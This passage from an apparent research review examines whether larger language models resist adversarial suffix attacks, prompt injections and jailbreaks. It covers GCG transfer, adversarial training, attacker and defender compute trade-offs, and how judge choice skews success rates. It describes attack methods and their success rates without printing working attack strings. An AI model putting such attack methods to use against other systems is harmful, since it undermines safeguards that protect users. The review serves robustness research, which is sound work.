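Most of the decline within the Qwen family comes between the smaller source model and Qwen3-32B. That drop doesn't measure the effect of size, because GCG had optimised the strings on the source model and the researchers had picked cases that worked there. Comparing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-235B is fairer, since neither was used in the search. Over this sevenfold increase in parameters, single-task strings hardly changed in success rate, while universal strings fell by about six percentage points. Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model, so although it has more parameters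 in total than Qwen3-32B, it uses fewer for each token, about 22 billion.

The optimised tokens may not account for all of these successes, because the attacker's instruction stays in plain words between them. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the simulated Slack workspace and 20% in the banking tasks, but almost never in the other two settings.

The strings nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family. They failed on GPT-5-mini as well as GPT-5, so failure doesn't simply depend on how capable a model is within one company's range. Having a different developer and different training data seems to matter more here than being larger, which fits the findings on similarity.

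Jailbreak experiments published in the same month had less one-sided results. *SlotGCG* (2026) optimised universal tokens on Vicuna-7B and placed them at several positions within the request instead of only at the end. It tested the 388 requests from 2023 on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports success rates comparable to or higher than the original suffixes'. Jailbreaking may be the easier task, because any reply the judge labels harmful counts as a success, whereas an attack on an agent must make it call the right tool with the right details.

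In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) transferred GCG suffixes to Qwen3-8B and succeeded on 15% of 200 harmful requests. The paper lists the source model as Tulu3-8B-DPO in one place and Qwen2.5-0.5B in another, so it is unclear whether the suffixes transferred between model families.

### What a failed transfer can show

A successful transfer proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed transfer does not rule one out. The suffixes that Meade and colleagues transferred from Vicuna and Guanaco to Llama-2-7B-Chat had no effect on average, yet I-GCG broke the same model on every test request. The model was vulnerable to strings that a search on Vicuna would not have found.

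GPT-5 is a similar case. Strings from Qwen3-4B almost never worked on it, but Hofer and colleagues also attacked it directly with TAP, a black-box method in which another language model writes an injection, sees how the target responds and revises it. The average success rate was under 5%, but when the search aimed for universal injections, at least one of four attempts succeeded on 30% of the 80 combinations of task and instruction. Failed transfer is therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker can take control of the agent. TAP's injections were readable instructions, though, not strings of junk tokens, so they don't show that a working GCG string exists for GPT-5.

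When a string fails on a closed model, the cause may lie outside the model. The company can add filters, change the system prompt or block known attacks without announcing it, and Meade and colleagues gave this as a reason for not drawing conclusions from their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their suffixes before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working. They noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to check requests with a separate filter that the API didn't use, so the same suffix could fail on the website and succeed through the API.

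A failed transfer puts an upper limit on how often one suffix works. If a suffix fails on all of 300 randomly chosen requests, its true success rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1%. This limit applies only to that suffix and that version of the system. A failed transfer is more informative if the suffix works well on its source model, if the researchers try suffixes from many different sources, and if one of those sources was trained to imitate the target. Even then, it mainly shows that an attacker will have to search on the target itself, which takes more effort.

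Transfer rates are a poor way to compare the robustness of large and small models. A large model may resist a suffix because it is robust or because it has little in common with the small model used to find it. To tell which, researchers have to attack each model directly, with the same method and enough effort to give the search a fair chance.

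## Does size by itself make a model harder to fool?

In computer vision, deeper and wider networks have tended to resist adversarial inputs better. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size also helps language models, using models that span three orders of magnitude in size. Without safety training, larger models were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. Size helped more consistently once the researchers trained the models on adversarial examples, but the attacker kept the advantage at every size they studied.

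### Classifiers instead of chatbots

Most of the models in the study classify text instead of writing replies. To build these, the researchers replaced the last layer of pretrained language models with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The attacker adds a string to the end of the text to make the model choose the wrong label. A spam email with ten junk tokens at the end is still spam, so the attack has worked if the filter lets it through, and nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful.

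Classifiers also allow a fair test of very small models. Small chatbots often fail to refuse harmful requests even when nobody attacks them, whereas a classifier with 7.6 million parameters can sort spam from ordinary email with 98% accuracy. The results also have some direct practical use, because developers use classifiers to filter what goes into and comes out of chatbots.

The main models come from Pythia, a family built for research. Its models come in ten sizes but share an architecture, a training procedure and a dataset of about 300 billion tokens. With the new last layer, they range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a newer and much more capable family from Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Alibaba trained it on up to 18 trillion tokens and has disclosed less about the training process.

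The six tasks vary a lot in difficulty. The accuracies below are the lowest that the smallest and largest Pythia models reached before any attack:

| Task | What the model decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
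| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant | 59.4% | 68.8% |

Howe and colleagues calculated the attack success rate using only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, because a model that gets an attacked example wrong might have got it wrong anyway. If a filter sorts 90 of 100 emails correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90, the attack success rate is 50%.

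This rule works less well on Helpful and Harmless. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a model with 61% accuracy probably gets many of its correct answers by luck or by a narrow margin. A small change to the input could flip those answers, so flipping them is weak evidence about the model's robustness.

The researchers used three attacks. The simplest, RandomToken, adds ten random tokens and tries new ones until it succeeds or reaches its limit, which was 1,280 attempts in the main comparison. GCG also adds ten tokens, but it chooses them with gradients and tests 128 candidates per step, so ten steps test as many strings as RandomToken's limit allows. BEAST, which needs no gradients, builds a string of 25 tokens from left to right. All three attack each example separately, which makes them stronger than attacks that look for a universal suffix.

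### Larger models without safety training

Film reviews showed the clearest benefit from size. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost 100% of the reviews and the largest on less than 20%. Size made no difference on WordLength.

In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), a co-author of the study, said that attack success on spam fell from roughly 90% to 10% across the whole range of model sizes. But GCG succeeded more often on the model with 6.7 billion parameters than on the one with 124 million, which is over 50 times smaller. Gleave called the overall picture "a mess" and pointed out that even the improvement on spam is small for a thousandfold increase in size.

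These rates can't be compared between tasks because Howe and colleagues ran GCG for ten steps on spam, film reviews and passwords, but for only two on the other three tasks. They did this to keep the rates from bunching near 0% or 100%. RandomToken and BEAST produced a similar pattern on Pythia, though model size had a weaker effect.

Some of the irregularity comes from chance. For the preliminary report *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) collected several copies each of Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters, all from the last 3% of pretraining, and fine-tuned them in the same way. Copies of the same model should have been nearly equivalent, but robustness varied widely among copies of the larger models. The choice of copy or random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

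The researchers suggest that training can produce many solutions that do equally well on ordinary text but differ on attacked text, and that size has little influence on which one results. Pythia's developers pretrained each size only once. The main study repeated the fine-tuning at least three times per model, but that can't average out chance differences from pretraining, so a bump in the curve at one size may not be caused by size.

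The results for Qwen2.5 were no clearer. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen classifiers seemed more robust on film reviews and Harmless, but not on spam, and not obviously on Helpful. The differences between sizes were also smaller than for Pythia, partly because the range of sizes is narrower. The researchers suspect that the training data also reduced the differences. Larger models generated much of the text that Qwen2.5 was trained on, and the small models may have gained some robustness from it, which would make their own size matter less.

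Howe and colleagues also used GCG to attack five Qwen2.5 chat models, with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and GPT-4o as the judge. Every increase in size, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, made the model more robust. The researchers counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, which were about 56% of the requests for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. This rule is unlikely to have created the trend, because the smallest model probably refused the most blatant requests, which should have made it look more robust.

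Howe and colleagues think the safety training these chat models had gone through explains the difference. The curve resembles those of their classifiers after several rounds of training on attacked examples, but the resemblance is weak evidence. All five models belong to one family, so the test can't show whether safety training works better on larger models or whether Alibaba trained the larger ones differently.

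### What extra effort buys the attacker

More computation helped attackers much more predictably than size helped defenders. Let $\rho$ be the attack success rate and $C$ the computation spent on one example. Over the range they tested, Howe and colleagues found roughly a straight line between the logarithm of the computation and the logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10} C + b$$

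The slope $a$ shows how much the attacker gains by using more computation. With a slope of 1, ten times the computation multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a success rate of 1% rises to about 9%, and one of 50% to about 91%. With a slope of 0.5, the same gains would take a hundred times the computation. Larger models often had lower starting points and gentler slopes, both of which help the defender.

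There were exceptions. For GCG on passwords and word lengths, model size hardly affected the slope. For BEAST on spam, larger Pythia models had steeper slopes, so extra effort by the attacker helped more against them.

Comparing the attacker's costs across sizes takes some care. Every attack runs the model many times, so a larger model always costs more to attack in FLOPs, even if it is just as easy to fool. Howe and colleagues therefore divided the cost of the attack by the cost of pretraining. They estimated pretraining as

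$$C_{\text{pretraining}} \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. All the Pythia models had the same $D$, so pretraining and attack steps both cost more in direct proportion to $N$, and a given fraction of pretraining pays for about the same number of attack steps at every size. Measured this way, larger Pythia models were usually still harder to attack. The Qwen2.5 models needed similar numbers of steps whatever their size.

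### Counting the attacker's bits

One theory predicts that size should hardly matter. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposes that models are vulnerable because the attacker controls far more of the input than is needed to determine the output. A typical image classifier takes about 150,000 numbers as input and assigns one of 1,000 classes. With so many numbers to adjust, the attacker can nearly always find a change that produces the desired class.

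Fort tested this on language models by changing activations directly. The attack altered the lists of numbers that represent the first few tokens, just after the embedding layer, and used gradients to make the model continue with a chosen sequence of random tokens. Fort then measured the longest sequence that the attack could force exactly, half of the time. This length, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number of attacked positions, $a$:

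$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one attacked position controls. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, it was over 100.

To compare models, Fort converted both sides into bits. If each position holds $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, the attacker controls $dp$ bits there. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, or about 15.6 for these models. The number of input bits needed to control one output bit, which Fort calls attack resistance, is then

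$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

The smallest Pythia model has 512 numbers of 16 bits per position, which makes 8,192 bits, and one position controls 24.2 tokens, or about 378 bits. Its resistance is therefore 8,192 / 378, or 21.7. The other models compare as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per position | Tokens controlled per position | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
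| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Resistance stayed between 15 and 25 across a 40-fold range of Pythia sizes, with no steady trend. An attacker who controls one position has more power over a larger model, but only because the position holds more numbers. The two Microsoft Phi models have the same size and width, yet one has almost twice the resistance of the other. Differences in their training therefore seem to have affected resistance more than size did within the Pythia family.

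Someone typing a prompt can choose only tokens, not activations, and each token gives them about 15.6 bits, however wide the model is. Fort also tried replacing tokens in the smallest Pythia model and needed about eight of them to force a single output token. That is about eight input bits per output bit, compared with 21.7 for the activation attack. The figures are fairly close, considering that the activation attack controls over 500 times as many bits at each position.

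If token attacks also need the same number of bits at every model size, a suffix of a given length should control large and small models about equally well. Fort ran the token attack on only one model, so this remains untested there. The activation attack could also change activations by any amount, and its targets were random, so it didn't test whether models would refuse. The results are evidence that larger models aren't inherently harder to steer, but they don't show whether larger models are easier to train to resist attacks.

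### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training is a direct way to test that. Howe and colleagues started from their fine-tuned classifiers and repeated three steps:

1. They attacked 200 training examples and added the results, with the correct labels, to a growing pool.
2. They drew 1,000 examples from the pool and from the 20,000 original ones. At most 800 were attacked examples, with a preference for recent ones and those that fooled the model most.
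3. They trained the model on these 1,000 examples, saved a copy, and attacked the updated model in the next round.

As a model improves, an attack of fixed strength soon stops finding mistakes. The researchers therefore raised GCG from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last. They planned 60 rounds for the smallest Pythia model and five for the largest, to make their total compute more similar. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, so the models didn't become robust by getting worse at their tasks.

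Adversarial training made models of every size harder to fool. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute had succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used only 0.001% of pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

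Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model with 100 million parameters needs 30 rounds of training and one with a billion needs ten. The larger model sees a third as many examples, but each round takes ten times as much computation, so its training takes over three times as much in total. A developer who generates attacks automatically may care more about computation. If people have to write the attacks by hand, examples are scarce, and the larger model has the advantage of needing fewer.

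The preliminary report had suggested a larger benefit from size. After 30 rounds of training, larger models seemed to level off at lower attack success rates than smaller ones, although the researchers warned that the small models might catch up with more training. In the later experiments, large and small models improved at similar rates, so a large model that started out more robust kept its lead without extending it.

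### Attacks the training didn't include

A developer can't train a model on every attack in advance, so it matters whether training against one attack also protects against others. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST and a version of GCG that ran for twice as many steps. Larger models had no particular advantage in either case.

Training on a weak attack gave contradictory results. In the preliminary report, training on random tokens made models more resistant to GCG only if they had more than about 100 million parameters. In the main study, small models gained more from this training than large ones, and GCG's success rate on the small models fell from over 95% to under 75%. Howe and colleagues suggest that a simple rule, such as discounting odd text at the end of the input, is enough to help a small model that had almost no resistance, whereas a large model needs harder examples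 to improve. The training procedure also changed between the two studies, so it is unclear which result would replicate.

Size helped most when the adversarial string appeared in a different position from the one used in training. The researchers trained models against strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings placed 90% of the way through it. Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness. Smaller ones improved more slowly, and some stopped improving. The difficulty of the task also mattered. The smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) handled the new position on the spam task but not on Harmless.

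No model of any size reliably resisted a string placed at the start of the text, though this result comes from only one run per model because the attack takes a lot of compute. An attacker testing suffixes can process the original text once and reuse that work for every candidate string, but each new prefix means processing all the text after it again. Still, it is easy to put a string in front of a request, and tests on Vicuna and Mistral showed that such prefixes work on chat models too. The larger classifiers had learned something more general than ignoring the last ten tokens, but it didn't extend to the whole text.

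### Who gains when both sides spend more?

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation that a developer spends on adversarial training against the computation that an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. Each model has its own curve, and both axes are logarithmic and measured as fractions of pretraining. On such a plot, a straight line with slope $s$ means that

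$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where $D$ is the cost of the defence, $A$ is the cost of the attack on one example, and $c$ sets the height of the line.

If the slope were exactly 1, doubling the compute used for defence would force the attacker to double theirs. Gleave described roughly this relationship in the October 2024 talk, but the final results are worse for the defender, with slopes below 1 for every model. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a developer who uses four times as much compute for training forces the attacker to use only $4^{0.5} = 2$ times as much, and a developer who uses a hundred times as much forces the attacker to use only ten times as much. The attacker can therefore maintain the same success rate while increasing compute more slowly than the developer does.

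The developer also starts out using much more compute. Gleave said that adversarial training took orders of magnitude more than the attack it was meant to stop. This comparison is a little unfair to the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker has to use more compute for each example. An attacker who succeeds 2% of the time would also need about 50 attempts per success on average. But a universal suffix would remove much of this work, and the study didn't test any.

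Encouragingly, the curves shift up and to the left as models get larger. When developers use the same fraction of pretraining compute on defence, the attacker has to use a larger fraction, so $c$ in the formula increases. If $c$ kept increasing while developers held their fraction fixed, an attack would eventually take more compute than the training. This is why Howe and colleagues say that defence could have the advantage in the long run.

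Models could have to become far larger before defending one takes as little compute as attacking it. Suppose defence takes 500 times as much compute as one attack, and every tenfold increase in model size halves that ratio (both numbers are invented). The two would then be equal after about nine tenfold increases, which would make the model a billion times larger. If the ratio fell faster, they would be equal at a much smaller size, but Howe and colleagues don't estimate that size.

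Their forecast also extends well beyond the data. The plot for spam covers nine Pythia models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters, and defence compute of roughly 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute. Before adversarial training, the trend on this task reversed within that range of sizes, so a steady shift among these models may not continue in much larger ones.

Better methods could move the curves in either direction. GCG takes a lot of compute to produce training examples, and Howe and colleagues note that attacking a model's internal activations instead could reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. Attackers also have faster tools than GCG, such as I-GCG, and can choose a method that the developer didn't train against. When Howe and colleagues moved the adversarial string away from the end of the text, the slopes became even less favourable to the defender.

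Gleave doubts that size changes the balance between attackers and defenders much in practice, because attackers have reason to spend more on attacking larger models. Those models are harder to exploit, but a successful attacker can also do more with them.

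## Are larger safety-trained chat models harder to break?

Most of the experiments by Howe and colleagues used classifiers, which don't refuse requests, so they can't show whether size helps a chatbot keep to its safety training. Their small test on Qwen2.5 chat models suggests that it does, since every increase in size made the model more robust. Other studies of chat models disagree, partly because the models they compared differed in more than size, and partly because researchers counted successful attacks differently.

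### Human testers in 2022

The idea that safety-trained models get harder to break as they grow is older than GCG and comes from red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find its weaknesses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts on Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The crowdworkers chatted with a randomly assigned model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one. They wrote their attacks by hand, so the results don't directly concern adversarial suffixes.

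Each size came in four versions. The first was a plain language model prompted with one example conversation, and the second was prompted with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third used rejection sampling, generating 16 replies and showing only the two rated least harmful by a preference model trained on the crowdworkers' choices. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning to score well with the same kind of preference model.

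The answer depended on how the conversations were scored. When the preference model scored the worst reply in each conversation, the reinforcement-learning models were clearly harder to break at larger sizes, and the other versions showed no trend. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend for any version.

The preference model's scores are doubtful evidence, because reinforcement learning had trained the models specifically to raise them. A larger model may just be better at getting high scores. The crowdworkers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are noisy. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among all the raters was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This much noise could easily have hidden a modest benefit from size.

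Ganguli and colleagues paired each model with a preference model of the same size, so the 52-billion-parameter model differed from the smaller ones both in its own size and in the size of the preference model it learned from. The safety method mattered more than size. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to break overall, though often because their answers were evasive.

### Six model families and one judge

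*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect with automated attacks and didn't find it. The study ran 18 attacks on 33 models. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B judged the replies, except those to requests for copyrighted text. This judge counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result is poor, such as broken code. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness to help from its ability.

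Within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and robustness. The rates below, in per cent, are for the benchmark's 200 standard requests, with a separate GCG suffix for each:

| Family | Billions of parameters | Success with GCG | Success with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 / 13 / 70 | 34.5 / 28.0 / 36.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
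| Vicuna | 7 / 13 | 90.0 / 87.0 | 21.5 / 13.5 |
| Baichuan 2 | 7 / 13 | 80.5 / 87.0 | 14.0 / 12.5 |
| Qwen | 7 / 14 | 79.5 / 83.5 | 7.0 / 9.5 |
| Koala | 7 / 13 | 82.5 / 83.0 | 49.5 / 29.5 |
| Orca 2 | 7 / 13 | 56.0 / 58.0 | 41.0 / 44.0 |

With 200 requests, chance could produce any of the differences in GCG's success rate within a family. But in five of the six families, the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, so only Llama 2 tests the effect of scale on GCG well. The researchers didn't run GCG on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. They tried only suffixes optimised on Llama 2 and Vicuna models. These worked on 36.6% of the standard requests, compared with 48.4% and 46.0% for the smaller Qwen models. The lower rate may only mean that the largest Qwen has less in common with the source models, as with other failed transfers.

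Larger models resisted universal suffixes better in some families but not in others. When Mazeika and colleagues optimised one suffix for many requests, success on Llama 2 fell from 20.0% at 7 billion parameters to 8.7% at 13 billion and 5.5% at 70 billion. It also fell on Orca 2, from 46.3% to 28.8%, but rose on Baichuan 2, from 62.8% to 74.0%. In the other three families, it changed by five percentage points or less. Meade and colleagues repeated a search for a universal suffix and found that the result depended heavily on luck, so the decline on Llama 2 could be accidental. Alternatively, a single string may be less likely to work on every request to a larger model, even though separate strings work as well as they do on smaller models.

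Differences between families were much larger, and one has a fairly clear cause. The Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat models in this test started from the same base models. At seven billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 90.0% of requests to Vicuna and 34.5% to Llama 2 Chat, and the gap was slightly wider at 13 billion. Because size and pretraining were the same, the later training must account for this difference of more than 50 percentage points. By comparison, a tenfold increase in size within Llama 2 Chat changed the rate by 1.5 points.

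Large models look slightly easier to break in the benchmark's overall figures. Over all 400 text requests, GCG's success rate was 32.5% on the smallest Llama 2 model, 30.0% on the middle one and 37.5% on the largest. A quarter of these requests ask for copyrighted text, and they count as successes only if the model reproduces it. Success on these requests rose from 3% on the smallest model to 10% on the largest, probably because smaller models can't reproduce the text. That accounts for about a third of the overall increase between the two models. Most of the rest comes from requests with accompanying material, such as a profile of a person to deceive, where success rose from 58% to 68%.

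### Two steep declines

Two newer studies found that GCG and one of its descendants work much less well on larger models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked three models using requests from AdvBench and a second set that asks for harmful computer code. They counted replies without refusal phrases and also had GPT-4o judge them. The success rates, in per cent, were:

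| Requests and counting rule | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, no refusal phrase | 93.3 | 68.7 | – |
| AdvBench, GPT-4o | 62.6 | 39.9 | 4.0 |
| Code, no refusal phrase | 92.7 | 80.6 | – |
| Code, GPT-4o | 66.1 | 63.4 | 12.3 |

The three models come from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, so their data, architecture and safety training all differ. GPT-OSS-20B is also the only one that reasons before it answers, and it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. Since the other two models are both very small, the only evidence for a trend with size is one larger model that also differs from them in many other ways.

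The two small models don't show a consistent trend either. The larger one resisted better on AdvBench but not on the code requests, where GPT-4o's success rates for the two models differ by 2.7 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of about four points between repeated runs.

Cakar and colleagues avoided most of these differences by testing a single family, Google's Gemma 3. They ran 500 steps of Soft-GCG, their fast continuous method, on each of four sizes and counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. The success rate was 100% at 270 million parameters, 57.7% at one billion, 33.6% at four billion and 0% at 12 billion. They didn't test the 27-billion-parameter version because the attack had already stopped working.

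The smallest model's 100% success rate is spurious because the model had become incoherent, and gibberish contains no refusals. Success still declines steeply across the other three sizes. The result at 12 billion parameters is probably the most reliable, since counting refusal phrases usually exaggerates success. However, this method can also miss successes if a model apologises and then answers anyway.

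All Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, roughly twice as many as Llama 3, which gives Soft-GCG more scores to adjust. This may make the whole family harder to attack with this method, but it doesn't explain why the larger models resist better. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way. They didn't examine the Gemma models' internals to test this, and Arditi and colleagues had switched off refusals in models of up to 72 billion parameters by removing a single direction.

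### An attack that always worked on the larger model

The prompt injection tests in *Claudini* had the opposite result. They targeted Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3 that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted material. It comes in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes. The researchers took 50 ordinary instructions, attached an injection with a 20-token suffix to each, and counted the attack as successful if the model answered "Hacked" instead of following the instruction.

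The best agent-designed method, which was not developed for either model or for prompt injection, succeeded 92% of the time on the smaller model and 100% on the larger one. The best existing method, even after tuning, succeeded 82% of the time on the larger model.

The attack had ten times as much compute for the larger model, $10^{18}$ FLOPs instead of $10^{17}$, but this allowed only about 14% more steps, because a model with 70 billion parameters takes nearly nine times as many FLOPs to run as one with 8 billion.

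With 50 instructions, the two models differ by four successes, which could be chance, so the test doesn't show that the larger model is weaker. It also couldn't have detected a moderate benefit from size, because the attack nearly always worked, which left little room for a difference. A weaker attack might have shown one.

The task is also quite different from a jailbreak. The target is a single harmless word, so the attack has to distract the model from its instructions but doesn't have to make it produce anything it was trained to withhold. But nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful, which avoids a large source of error in the other studies.

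### How the count changes the answer

Most of the declines with size come from studies that counted refusal phrases or relied on an AI judge, and the two methods can give widely different results. In the earlier test by Cakar and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 39% of replies contained no refusal phrase even without a suffix, although AI judges found no harmful replies. That 39% is higher than their result for Gemma 3 at four billion parameters, although the requests were different. They didn't report how often the Gemma models avoided refusal phrases without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the 57.7% and 33.6% was due to the suffixes.

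Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that a jailbreak should count only to the extent that the attacker gets useful information. Their judge is a language model that reads the request and the reply. It decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates

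$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Suppose the kitchen assistant gives a recipe for bread that is rated 4 for specificity and 5 for being convincing. These ratings become 0.75 and 1, so the score is 0.875. If the assistant says "Sure, here is how to bake a loaf" and then recommends a bakery, both ratings might be 1 and the score would be 0, the same as for a refusal.

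To check the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies produced by 17 jailbreaks and used the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48, while the StrongREJECT and HarmBench judges were both within about 0.01 of the human average. Phrase matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the StrongREJECT judge, so the jailbreaks that phrase matching rated highest tended to be those that people found least useful. A later comparison on two datasets, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), also found that StrongREJECT performed consistently well and that HarmBench remained competitive.

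A counting rule can exaggerate attack success more for one model than another, which can distort comparisons between them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG on 50 requests to Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B. When replies without refusal phrases counted as successes, GCG succeeded on 34% of requests to Llama 2 and 90% to Vicuna. When a Qwen3 model judged the replies by StrongREJECT's criteria, the rates were 18% and 34%. The gap between the two models, which are the same size, shrank from 56 percentage points to 16.

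Changing the judge can reverse which model looks safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight counting rules to the same set of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B replies to GCG attacks. A human annotator found almost no difference, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench judge gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which would make Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which would make it look more dangerous.

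Both judges made errors that affected one model more than the other. The HarmBench judge missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, nearly all of which produced fake news, fake reviews or similar misinformation. The moderation tool reads only the reply, and it flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. Tan and colleagues also showed GPT-4o only the reply, so it could recognise dangerous text but couldn't check whether the text answered the request.

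Even with a good judge, the success rate depends on which scores count as a success. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or higher and 1.3% counting only 5s. Their human labels may also be wrong, since they came from one person, who couldn't always tell whether a claim in a reply was true.

The choice of judge can change the measured success rate as much as model size supposedly does. In an example that does not involve suffix attacks, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes 12 million replies from one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to randomly altered requests. An IBM safety model, Granite Guardian, classified 4.4% of the replies as jailbroken, while the HarmBench judge classified 0.3% of the same replies that way. The two rates differ by a factor of about 15. The success rates that Tan and colleagues measured on AdvBench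 with GPT-4o also differ by a factor of about 15 between their smallest and largest models.

### Whether ability should count

A judge that scores answers by usefulness measures a model's ability as well as its willingness to help. In an invented example, a small kitchen assistant answers 60 of 100 forbidden bread questions with vague recipes that score 0.3, while a large one answers only 30 but with excellent recipes that score 0.9. Counting refusals as 0, the average score is 0.18 for the small model and 0.27 for the large one. The attacker gets more from the large model even though it refuses more often.

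The HarmBench rule counts an attack as successful whenever the model tries to comply, so the small model would look worse, with an attack success rate of 60% against the larger model's 30%. This rule is better for testing whether safety training gets stronger with size, while the StrongREJECT score is better for estimating how much harm a successful attack could do.

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to lower the quality of its answers. They first noticed this when they tried to reproduce a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4, but the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. If larger models cope better with strange prompts, scores for how useful the answers are will tend to rise with model size even when refusal rates stay the same. None of the studies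 that compare sizes measured this effect.

### Models that comply before anyone attacks

Small models often answer harmful requests without an attack. Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model that Tan and colleagues tested, refused only about 56% of harmful requests before any attack. Those requests came from a different benchmark, but much of the 62.6% success rate that Tan and colleagues report may still not be due to the suffix. They report that GPT-OSS-20B almost never complied without a suffix, but give no such baseline for the two small models.

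In HarmBench, GCG succeeded on about 83% of standard requests against both sizes of Koala, but without an attack the smaller model already complied with 49.5% and the larger with 29.5%. If the suffix never turned an answer into a refusal, GCG broke about 65% of the smaller model's refusals and 76% of the larger one's. So although the larger model refused more requests without an attack, its refusals seem to have been easier to break.

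Refusing ordinary requests and resisting optimised suffixes are therefore different abilities, and size may improve the first without improving the second. Readers can't separate the two abilities if a study doesn't report how its models behave without an attack.

Testing each request only once can also miss harmful requests that a model will comply with even without an attack. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of HarmBench's standard requests when it gave one reply to each, always choosing the most likely token. Nguyen and colleagues gave the same model 50 unaltered AdvBench requests 100 times each, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the Qwen3 judge counted a success on half the requests.

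### One number of steps for every size

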